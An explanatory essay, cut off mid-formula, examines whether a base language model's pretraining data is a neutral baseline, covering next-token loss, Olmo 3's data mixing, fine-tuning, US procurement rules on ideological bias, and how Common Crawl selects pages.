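# Whether a language model's pretraining distribution is a neutral baseline

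## How a base model is made and what it copies

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two broad steps. In pretraining, they collect a very large amount of text, called the pretraining corpus, and adjust the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model. In fine-tuning, they train the base model further on instructions, demonstrations of good answers, or judgements about which of two answers is better. The chat assistants that most people know are fine-tuned models.

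Unlike an assistant, a base model produces a plausible continuation of whatever kind of document the prompt resembles. Given an exam question, it may answer, or it may write more exam questions, because they often appear in lists. Researchers who find a political or moral slant in a chat assistant want to know which stage of training introduced it, and the base model seems like the natural baseline for comparison. Whether it can serve as one depends on exactly what it copies.

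### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a token as the smallest unit of a model's data, which can be a byte, a character, a piece of a word or something longer. During training, the model receives a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty.

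Averaged over a corpus of N tokens, the penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it.

As an example of minimising this quantity, suppose that "The new tax is" occurs ten times in the training text, followed seven times by "unfair" and three times by "fair", with no other context that helps predict which. If the model gives "unfair" probability p and "fair" probability 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). The average is 0.693 at p = 0.5. It rises to 0.765 at p = 0.9, because the three cases of "fair" add large penalties. It is lowest, at 0.611, when p = 0.7, which is the proportion of "unfair" in the text.

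The same holds in general. Write q for the proportions in which continuations follow a given context in the training text, and p for the model's probabilities. The average penalty then splits into two parts:

H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. D(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. Lowering the loss therefore means moving p towards q. The formula has no term for truth or fairness, so a model that split its forecast evenly between the two verdicts on the tax would have a higher loss than one that reproduced the seven-to-three majority.

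Real models only approximate this optimum. Most long contexts occur once in a corpus, so a model has to generalise from similar passages, and its capacity to do so is limited. The proportions also depend on the context. Putting "From the taxpayers' league newsletter" in front of the phrase changes the best forecast, so no single forecast can be treated as the model's verdict on the tax. The output also depends on how a user draws text from the model. Sampling at random from the forecast yields "unfair" about seven times in ten, while always taking the most likely token yields it every time.

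The distribution q describes the text as the model received it in training, so a page that the developers feed in twice counts twice, and a page that they discard does not count. The pretraining distribution is therefore the corpus weighted by how often each page is used. Albalak and colleagues note that a dataset's distribution strongly affects the capabilities and properties of the model trained on it, as one would expect from the mathematics. To know what a base model copies, one has to know how its developers arrived at the proportions of its training data.

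### From crawled pages to a corpus

Outsiders cannot find out what most leading models were trained on. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence complains that the data behind frontier models has increasingly become a black box. Olmo 3, made by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is one of the exceptions. Ai2 (2025) unveiled the model in November 2025 and released its full 5.9-trillion-token dataset, and the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry confirms that the base model's training data is public and documented. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Commercial developers may train their models differently, but most open models go through the same stages as Olmo 3.

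The process starts with crawling, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it can reach. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, took most of their web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, using 104 snapshots with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Software then extracted the text, removing each page's code and keeping the readable words.

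That left 252.6 billion documents, many of them duplicates. Filtering then removed web addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, and documents full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language detector kept only the documents with English text, so a model trained on the result copies, at most, the English-language part of the web. Together these steps cut the collection by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion documents.

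Deduplication, which removes identical and nearly identical documents, cut the remaining documents by three quarters, to 9.7 billion. Most of those removed were exact copies. Ettinger and colleagues then used one classifier to sort the surviving pages into 24 topics and another to score their quality, and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. This let them raise or lower the share of pages from any of the 480 resulting bins.

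The team's last step before training was to decide how much of each kind of text the model should receive. Besides web pages, it had collected academic PDFs, computer code, mathematical text and encyclopedias. The table gives the amounts that Ettinger and colleagues report for the pool of cleaned text and for the final mix, named Dolma 3 Mix. The pool shares are calculated from their token counts.

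| Source | Tokens in the pool | Share of the pool | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
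| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 100% | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Code and mathematics make up a several times larger share of the mix than of the pool, which is possible only because the model trains on much of that text more than once. To choose the proportions, the team trained many very small models on different mixes, scored them on benchmark tasks, and used the scores to predict which mix would do best. For web pages, the team sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software development as a result. The candidate mixes were scattered around the pool's own proportions, which the team calls the natural distribution, but the winning mix departed from them wherever that improved the benchmark score.

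Quality scores added a second set of weights. Within each topic, the best-scoring pages could enter the mix up to seven times, and the worst were left out. In Ettinger and colleagues' example curve, the bottom 40 per cent is left out and the top 5 per cent appears seven times. In the tax example, if the three pages with "fair" had been in that top tier and the seven with "unfair" in a middle tier that enters once, the count would have become 21 to 7. The best forecast for "unfair" would then have fallen from 0.7 to 0.25 without anyone writing anything new about taxes or considering whether the tax was fair.

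About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the mix, roughly 1.2 per cent of those that entered the pipeline. The loss of distinct content was smaller than that percentage suggests, because tens of billions of the discarded documents were duplicates.

### Mid-training

Olmo 3 Base was still not finished after its main pretraining run. Many developers now add another stage, called mid-training, before fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a given text was in a model's training data, describes mid-training as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve chosen skills such as mathematics, with adjustments to the parameters that get smaller and smaller. The model still predicts the next token, so it still copies the text it is trained on, but that text now comes from a different mixture.

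For Olmo 3, that text is Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, which has 100 billion tokens. Selected pages from Common Crawl make up 22.5 per cent of it. About 57 per cent is text that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic, which mostly means that a program or another language model wrote or rewrote it. This includes Reddit discussions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions, and step-by-step reasoning that other OpenAI models generated. The mix also contains instructions and answers from Tülu 3, a dataset that Ai2 had assembled for fine-tuning. Olmo 3 Base has therefore trained on the output of fine-tuned models and on examples of how an assistant should reply, even before any fine-tuning of its own.

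Mid-training added only 100 billion tokens to nearly six trillion, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the team's collection of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. In short trial runs during development, the team also compared versions of the Tülu 3 data with and without the special markers that chat software uses to separate speakers. Models trained on the version with markers copied them into their own answers and scored 0 on a set of school mathematics problems, against 49 for the version without, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answer. The team left the markers out of the final mix. Neither result concerns opinions, which may not shift as easily as mathematical skill.

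Developers also disagree about when to introduce such material. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data out of Olmo 3's main pretraining run, partly because it affects test results disproportionately. The K2 Team included about 950 billion words of it from the start, all written by a small fine-tuned model from web documents (*K2-V2*). Both teams call the resulting model a base model. After mid-training, Olmo 3 was trained further on a mix of long documents and mid-training text so that it could handle longer inputs.

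### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) lists the sizes for the smaller Olmo 3 model: 4.05 terabytes for the main pretraining run, 180 gigabytes for mid-training, and, for fine-tuning, 3 gigabytes of demonstrations and 810 megabytes of paired answers.

Developers first train the model on demonstrations, which are requests with example answers. This phase uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the model is still copying, but now from conversations the developers selected or commissioned. The next phase uses pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The target no longer depends on how often either kind of reply occurs on the web. In the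 final phase, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Some of the choices at this point are openly about conduct, which makes it easy to see the developer's values entering the model. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, Ettinger and colleagues included tens of thousands of requests meant to teach safe behaviour. They generated many of the demonstrations with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they filtered out examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

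People disagree about whether a language model is value-free before any fine-tuning. The choices developers make at that stage concern page quality, duplicates and benchmark scores, and aren't labeled as choices about values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers' values shaped a technical artifact through the definition of a quality filter. Others hold that a base model merely reflects the internet, and that any slant in an assistant must come from later tuning.

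## The argument that an unfiltered base model is value-free

The view that a base model merely reflects the internet rests on four premises:

1. The training objective rewards only accurate prediction, so it adds no preference of its own.
2. The training text is what people wrote, and the developer did not pick it.
3. A system that only reproduces what people wrote takes no side.
4. Developers' preferences enter at fine-tuning.

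The conclusion is that the base model is a neutral baseline, a starting point that favours no side, so any departure from it counts as bias. If so, a researcher could measure an assistant's bias by comparing the assistant with its base model, and a developer who wanted an unbiased assistant should change the base model as little as possible.

Premise 1 is close to true, because the cross-entropy loss has no term for opinions. But the loss averages over tokens, so long documents have more influence than short ones. The other premises are harder to judge, partly because people use "value-free" in several ways.

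### Four meanings of "value-free"

Someone who calls a base model value-free may mean that nobody intended to slant it, or that its developers did not judge which text was better or more important. They may also mean that its output does not favour one side of a dispute, or that the model has no evaluative content at all and never produces a verdict such as "unfair".

A model can be value-free in one of these ways and not in another. In the tax example, the developers made a judgement about quality when they repeated the three "fair" pages. This changed the model's forecast, although they did not intend to slant it. Without the filter there is no such judgement, but the forecast still favours "unfair" by seven to three, perhaps only because a taxpayers' league publishes a great deal. A developer could instead weight the pages so that both verdicts became equally likely. That would take intention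 and judgement, but many people would call the result less slanted.

A base model trained on ordinary writing will have evaluative content, because people praise, blame and advise one another all the time. The argument can survive that, since its premises need only the other meanings:

| Step | What it needs "value-free" to mean |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: the objective adds no preference | No developer judgement in the objective |
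| Premise 2: the text is what people wrote | No developer judgement in the choice of text |
| Premise 3: reproducing the text takes no side | No slant in the output |
| Premise 4: preferences enter at fine-tuning | No developer judgement before fine-tuning |
| Conclusion: the base model is a neutral baseline | No slant in the output |

Three of the premises are about how developers make the model, while the conclusion is about what the model writes. Only premise 3 connects the two. It assumes that a model takes no side if it reproduces views in the proportions in which they occur in a body of text. Whether this treats competing views impartially is a question about fairness, which facts about data collection cannot settle.

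Someone defending the argument might weaken premises 2 and 4 to say only that developers do not choose text with politics in mind. That is easier to believe, but it no longer supports the conclusion, because premise 3 applies to a system that reproduces what people wrote, and developers who select text for innocent reasons still reshape the corpus.

### The absolute and the comparative claim

The conclusion is that the base model favours no side. A weaker claim is that a base model is less value-laden than the fine-tuned model made from it.

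The claim that a fine-tuned model is more value-laden than its base model is true almost by definition if "value-laden" refers to the judgements developers have made. A fine-tuned model inherits every choice behind its base model, and its developers then make more. If the term refers to slant in the output, the claim has to be tested by measuring that slant, because fine-tuning could reduce it as well as add to it.

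Even where the comparative claim is true, it does not show that the base model is a neutral baseline. If a base model gives "unfair" a probability of 0.7 and the fine-tuned version gives it 0.5, fine-tuning has lowered the probability by 0.2, but either or both figures could be biased. Researchers can still use the base model as a point of comparison, just as a doctor can weigh a patient before and after a treatment without assuming that the first weight was healthy.

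### Who holds which version

People who make "uncensored" models, which answer requests that most assistants refuse, rely on something like premise 4. In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Eric Hartford explains that many open chat models are base models, such as Meta's LLaMA, fine-tuned on answers from ChatGPT. In his view, this gives them ChatGPT's refusals and "a liberal and progressive political bias". To avoid this, he took the instruction data behind the chat model WizardLM, deleted as many refusals and biased answers as he could, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the rest.

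Hartford wants a model without built-in restrictions so that other people can add their own: "Without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of." He does not claim that LLaMA was free of values. By "base" he means a model that already follows instructions, not a base model in the usual sense. He also denies that there is one correct set of values, and thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. A commenter asked how he would recognise a biased answer, and whether he would just be adding his own bias. Refusals are easier to recognise than biased answers because they tend to use stock phrases.

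Some researchers have also traced political slant to fine-tuning. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave political questionnaires to base and chat models. The chat models scored left of centre and the base models near the centre, but he treated the base models' result as inconclusive because they often failed to answer coherently. At most, this supports the comparative claim that base models are less politically slanted than chat models.

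### The US executive order on "woke AI"

US policy on government purchases similarly focuses on what developers add. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

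The order does not mention base models or imply that they are neutral, but it bans only intentional slanting. A developer who trained a model on web text without meaning to slant it would comply with the ban whatever the model then wrote. The order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses" in favour of a dogma, which again suggests deliberate interference. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by being open about ideological judgements. The Federal Register text lists the documents they might disclose: the system prompt (the standing instructions that an assistant receives before a conversation), specifications, evaluations and "other relevant documentation". Pretraining data could fall only under the last category.

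That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance requires agencies to ask vendors for basic documents such as model cards, which summarise how a developer trained and tested a model. Agencies that need more can ask about "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", including steps that affect factual accuracy and any training outside the United States. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

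In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, published a draft contract clause that went further. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the draft barred vendors from introducing partisan bias through training data as well as through fine-tuning or system prompts. That wording conflicted with premise 4 because it treated the data itself as a possible source of bias. GSA dropped it from the final clause of 28 September, which requires only "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

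The executive order is still in force. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that GSA's changes reflected how unworkable the order's requirement is (*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). GSA's clause still lets the government request documents tied to the order's principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October called compliance mandatory and gave military buyers template contract language.

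### Calibration

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can make a base model worse in some respect comes from OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent of them are correct.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, before and after fine-tuning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the fine-tuned one. This fits the mathematics of next-token prediction, which penalises systematic overconfidence. Fine-tuning on people's preferences has no such penalty and can push the model towards confident answers.

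Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked fine-tuned models to state their confidence in words or numbers as part of the answer. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the error. Some information about uncertainty therefore survives fine-tuning, even where the token probabilities no longer show it directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explained mathematically why ordinary pretraining should produce calibrated models, and showed that a calibrated base model will still make some factual errors.

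Calibration is good evidence for premise 1, because it shows that a model's forecasts follow the data without an added preference. It is much weaker evidence of neutrality. OpenAI could count how often the model was right on MMLU because the test has an answer key, but no such key exists for whether a tax is fair. On that question, a calibrated model can at best predict how often writers call the tax unfair.

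### Advocacy before and after fine-tuning

One recent study of political writing goes against the comparative claim. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The base model often completed them as an advocate would. It wrote that abortion access was "a right, not a privilege", and that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal health coverage, would "be a disaster for the American people". It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice, and used "we" for the American Civil Liberties Union in another.

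The fine-tuned model described both organisations from the outside. It called abortion a complex topic and began listing arguments for and against. Both versions gave similar advice on cooking a steak, a topic Tam had included as a non-political control.

The base model's output contained more advocacy, so by that measure it was the more value-laden of the two. A defender of the argument could reply that the advocacy went in both directions, and that a newspaper archive is not partisan just because each editorial in it is. That is a fair reply to these examples. They show that the base model's output takes sides on individual prompts, but 84 sentences are too few to establish whether it leans one way overall, especially because the wording of a sentence strongly affects how the model continues it.

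Tam also examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it reads. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam had found a direction in the fine-tuned model's activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. The 84 prompts' scores along this direction spanned about 1.75 in the base model but only 0.4 in the fine-tuned one. Because the direction comes from the fine-tuned model, the base model's scores don't reliably measure how partisan it is. In earlier experiments, however, pushing the fine-tuned model's activity along this direction had intensified partisan text, although sometimes for the wrong party. Tam concludes that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of partisanship in place but largely disconnects it from what the model writes.

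Listing both sides is itself a norm that developers chose to train into the fine-tuned Llama. That model therefore reflects more developer judgement than the base model, but its output contains less advocacy. Whether the base model is more value-free depends on whether "value-free" means less developer judgement or less advocacy.

### What developers put into base models

Premises 2 and 4 depend on a clear boundary between people's writing and developers' preferences, but developers of recent base models have not kept the two separate.

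Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen2 models (2024) describes using earlier Qwen models to filter out low-quality text and write new pretraining text. The developers also added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" during pretraining to make the model better at following instructions. Olmo 3's mid-training mix also includes instruction data.

Google's report on Gemma 2 (2024) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, meant to make both the base and fine-tuned versions less likely to produce harmful content. Deciding what is harmful is a value judgement, and Google's developers acted on it before fine-tuning began. The two smaller Gemma 2 models are also an exception to premise 1, because Google trained them to match the probabilities of a larger model instead of only predicting the token that actually came next.

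A model called "unfiltered" may be unfiltered in only one respect. The non-profit research group EleutherAI named one of its base models *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* because it had not removed text about biological threats from the training data, as it had for related models. EleutherAI trained the model mainly on about 500 billion tokens from DCLM, an English web corpus whose makers had already used a model to select pages for quality. It then trained the model on another 50 billion tokens, about 8.4 billion of which came from Flan, a collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers. EleutherAI still says the model has had no fine-tuning, which is correct in the usual sense of the word.

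The related models also test premise 4 directly. EleutherAI trained them with the same settings but varied which documents it filtered out. With the strictest filter in both stages of training, the average score on two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons fell from 39.7 to 29.9 per cent. The average on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent. Choosing documents for safety reasons therefore changed what the model could do, even without fine-tuning. The tests measured knowledge, though, and filtering might affect political opinions differently.

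Instruction data doesn't have to be political either. Much of Flan consists of tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, which may have little effect on what a model writes about taxes. Including Flan shows that the developers picked some of the text, contrary to premise 2, but it doesn't show that the model leans left or right.

Chatbot writing also gets into pretraining data by accident. When Penedo and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb, a large corpus drawn from Common Crawl, they counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as a large language model", in successive crawls. The phrases became much more common after early 2023. People use some of them too, so the count is only a rough indicator. But Olmo 3's training data includes web pages from as late as the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and text copied from a chatbot reflects some of that chatbot's fine-tuning.

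### Base models that refuse requests

Some base models refuse harmful requests. Chatbot text on the web probably explains some of this, but it cannot explain all of it, because a base model whose pretraining corpus dates from 2020, before such text was common, also refuses. In one informal test, that model, Pythia 12B, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every request, although many of the refusals made little sense.

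A possible reason is that the model has learned how different characters behave. In ordinary writing, assistants sometimes decline to help with a crime, so a model that predicts what an assistant would do next may decline as well. It might predict fewer scruples from a character called a henchman. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, refusals can arise from prediction alone, without any training to refuse. The model's conduct would also depend on the role that the prompt suggests, so researchers would have no single way of behaving to use as a baseline.

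Restricting the argument to older models such as Pythia would avoid the problem of chatbot text. Premise 2 would still be in doubt, because Pythia's corpus consists of sources its makers selected. The argument would also no longer cover the newer base models whose developers mix instructions and synthetic text into pretraining.

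## Why the internet has no single distribution of text

The internet has no natural proportions until someone decides what belongs to it, what to count and how much weight each item gets. This is a problem for one possible defense of premise 2, which is that Pythia's makers should have selected nothing, because training on the whole internet in its natural proportions would produce a model that copies what people wrote.

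### Pages, words, authors and readers

Imagine a web with only three sites: an encyclopedia (100 pages of 2,000 words, 50 authors), a forum (1,000 pages of 100 words, 800 authors) and a news site (200 pages of 800 words, 10 authors). Each month the encyclopedia has 30,000 readers, the forum 10,000 and the news site 60,000. The tax from the earlier example comes up on every site, in proportion to the site's size. Of the verdicts on the tax, 50 per cent are "unfair" in the encyclopedia, 80 per cent on the forum and 20 per cent on the news site.

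| | By pages | By words | By authors | By readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 8% | 43% | 6% | 30% |
| Forum | 77% | 22% | 93% | 10% |
| News site | 15% | 35% | 1% | 60% |
| Verdicts of "unfair" across all three sites | 68% | 46% | 78% | 35% |

The forum has the most pages and authors, the encyclopedia has the most words, and the news site has the most readers. The majority view on the tax also depends on which of these is counted, even though every column describes the whole of the same web. Someone who says that a model reflects "what people say online" may be thinking of authors, while "what is on the internet" sounds more like pages or words.

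Because the loss averages over tokens, training comes closest to the column for words, and one encyclopedia page counts about as much as 20 forum pages. The average journalist in the example contributes 16,000 words and the average forum user 125, so the journalist has 128 times the influence, even if nobody thinks journalists matter more. A developer could instead give every document or every author equal weight, but that would also be a choice.

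In real corpora too, the distribution depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) counts the sources of C4, a corpus that Google filtered from Common Crawl. The New York Times supplied the most pages, but Google's patent archive supplied the most tokens. The longest document in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens. The average document there has about 1,360, so in a count by tokens the encyclopedia has the weight of more than 20,000 average documents.

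Counting sites instead of pages makes a similar difference. In the March 2025 crawl, "sponsored" domains, which include .edu and .gov, accounted for 1.9 per cent of page addresses but only about 0.45 per cent of registered domains (Common Crawl, 2025).

### Where the web ends

Nobody knows how large the web is, because many sites create pages on request. An online calendar can produce a page for every future date, and a shop can produce one for every combination of search filters. In *CC as % of the web?*, a post to Common Crawl's mailing list, Allison (2025) asked how much of the open web the archive covers. Henry S. Thompson replied that it covers 0 per cent "to quite a few decimal places", because the open web is now unbounded.

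A developer therefore has to choose a target population, the linguists' term for all the language a corpus should represent. Leaving out obscure sites matters because popular sites differ from the rest. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), which includes some estimated figures, puts the share of sites in more than one language at 15 per cent for the whole web and 33.7 per cent for the million most visited sites.

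### How Common Crawl chooses pages

For most developers, the web is in practice whatever Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit, has archived. The organisation estimates that its archive supplies 70 to 90 per cent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. Olmo 3's training mix, at 76 per cent, fits that range, but outsiders cannot check the figure for most leading models.

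Common Crawl publishes a new crawl roughly every month. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). About two thirds of the pages came from addresses the crawler had visited before. Common Crawl's map of links from its June, July and August crawls contains 119.7 million domains, more than three times as many as the August crawl reached.

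The best account of how the crawler chooses comes from Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. Baack, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, and read its website and mailing list. Since 2017 the crawler has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, which measures how easily someone following links from other domains would arrive at a given one:

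H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over all other domains y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from domain y to domain x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing. If 10 domains linked directly to x and 60 were two links away, x would score 40.

The engineer told Baack that this measure is better than others at avoiding spam. It also favours sites that many other sites link to. A forum with few outside links ranks low however much its members write.

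Every page takes on its domain's score. The crawler then raises the priority of addresses that are new or not recently visited, and selects pages until it fills a monthly quota, with no fixed minimum score. Common Crawl's database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, while the director described stopping at about three billion pages per crawl.

Common Crawl's crawler takes only a sample of each site, with more pages from sites that rank higher. A monthly crawl therefore includes some Wikipedia articles but not all. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), written by three Common Crawl engineers, describes the main settings behind this: a budget for each host, thresholds for centrality, and cutoffs for deleting addresses. A post in the mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* adds that the crawler follows sitemaps,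 the lists of pages that site owners publish, only for "important" domains.

To save effort, the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026), so a single crawl underrepresents old, stable pages. The crawler also cuts off pages longer than 5 mebibytes; before March 2025, the limit was 1 mebibyte.

The crawler misses some text. It collects web pages and only rarely PDFs. Facebook and other large social media platforms have blocked it for years, and a growing number of news publishers now block it too. It also cannot access private messages or pages behind a login.

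### Languages

English is the most common language in Common Crawl. Baack attributes this partly to Common Crawl's computers being in the United States, because multilingual sites tend to show their English version to visitors from there. English is also the most common language on the web itself. In August 2026, 49.5 per cent of websites used English, followed by Spanish at 6.0 per cent and German at 5.9 per cent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These shares of websites may differ from the shares of pages or words.

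Many widely spoken languages barely appear in web crawls. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* (2026) puts Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, at 0.0127 per cent of the pages in the August 2026 crawl, or roughly 270,000 pages. An automated service compiled Keenable's report and had not finished checking its sources, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

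Common Crawl has tried to improve its coverage by asking volunteers for addresses in languages other than English. As of a 2025 update, 67 people had helped add more than 4,700 addresses (Common Crawl, 2025). The crawler can follow links from these addresses to further pages, so the number of pages added may be larger.

### What Common Crawl's staff think of its coverage

The engineer whom Baack interviewed said that Common Crawl's archive holds a very small part of the web. He called commentators' frequent description of it as a copy of the internet "absolutely not true". He considered the crawl "reasonably representative", but could not say exactly how. "Every year I keep losing faith in my understanding of the web," he said. The director preferred to call it an "academic sampling of the web", and thought that even defining comprehensive coverage was a task in itself.

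Skrenta (2026), in *Common Crawl Foundation*, writes that the Common Crawl dataset should represent the open web's languages, communities and cultures, and reports work on languages that large datasets often overlook. This goal differs from copying the web's existing proportions, which would leave small languages as rare as they are now.

Common Crawl's idea of neutrality concerns the people who use the archive. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google in 2007, worried that the company's data would give it a monopoly on innovation, and wanted smaller organisations to have that kind of data too. Apart from fighting spam, the staff leave judgements about content to whoever downloads the data. The director told Baack, for example, that the archive should not remove hate speech, because somebody might want to study how common it is. A developer who makes no judgements about content still gets text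 selected using the crawler's ranking.

### Who writes online

Even a crawler that reached every public page would collect text from only some people. People without internet access contribute nothing, and neither do those who go online only to read. Those who do write are not a cross-section of the public, according to the research on common sources of training text reviewed in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). Wikipedia has long had a gender imbalance among its editors, fewer of them come from rural areas, and a relatively small number of people wrote most of its content. Members of racial minorities made up 17 per cent of US newsroom staff in 2018, against 37 per cent of the population.

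In 2016, 71 per cent of users on Reddit, a large discussion site, were men, and 59 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Liberals made up 43 per cent and conservatives 19 per cent. These figures are old, and because some users post more often than others, the text on Reddit could be more or less skewed than its membership.

Reddit has also shaped training text through the links its users share. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, OpenAI collected the web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. This comes close to weighting pages by their readers, but it counts only readers who vote on Reddit. OpenAI did not release the corpus, so Gururangan and colleagues examined an open replica called OpenWebText.

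They found that 1 per cent of its 311,000 domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents. Each of those domains contributed about 1,900 documents on average, while each of the others contributed about six. The BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources, with 1.5 per cent each, and the top ten, nearly all of them news organisations, supplied more than a tenth of the corpus. Elazar and colleagues found that the largest source in C4, the New York Times, supplied less than 0.05 per cent of the pages. Both corpora come from the public web, but selecting pages by votes concentrated the first on a small number of British and American outlets.

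### Turning pages into text

Besides its code, a saved web page may contain an article, a menu, advertisements, a cookie notice and readers' comments. Anyone building a dataset from such pages has to choose which of this text to keep. Common Crawl provides both the original files and a plain-text version, so developers can use that version or extract the text themselves.

An extraction program that looks for one main article on each page may discard the replies on a forum as clutter. Suppose it keeps only the opening post, 20 of the 100 words, on each forum page in the three-site example. The forum's share of all words then falls from 22 to 5 per cent, and the share of "unfair" verdicts falls from 46 to 39 per cent, even though no one has removed a page or applied a quality filter.

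Programs can also keep too much. Among the most common ten-word sequences in C4, Elazar and colleagues found part of a standard blog notice about how to follow the responses to a post. In OSCAR, another web corpus, they found text from a comment form. Developers often try to remove such leftovers with simple rules. Baack describes one that keeps only lines ending with a punctuation mark. This removes most menus, but it would also delete headings, many poems and any post written without end punctuation.

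### Whether a larger crawl solves the problem

Such details don't necessarily average out over billions of pages, though a larger sample does reduce random error. If 60 per cent of the verdicts that a crawler can reach are "unfair", a random sample of 100 verdicts will typically miss that figure by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of a million by about 0.05.

However, the larger sample comes closer to the figure for reachable text, which may differ from the figure for all text. Let p be the share of "unfair" among all verdicts, r the share among those the crawler can reach, and s the share among those it cannot. If u is the proportion of verdicts out of reach, then

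r − p = u · (r − s)

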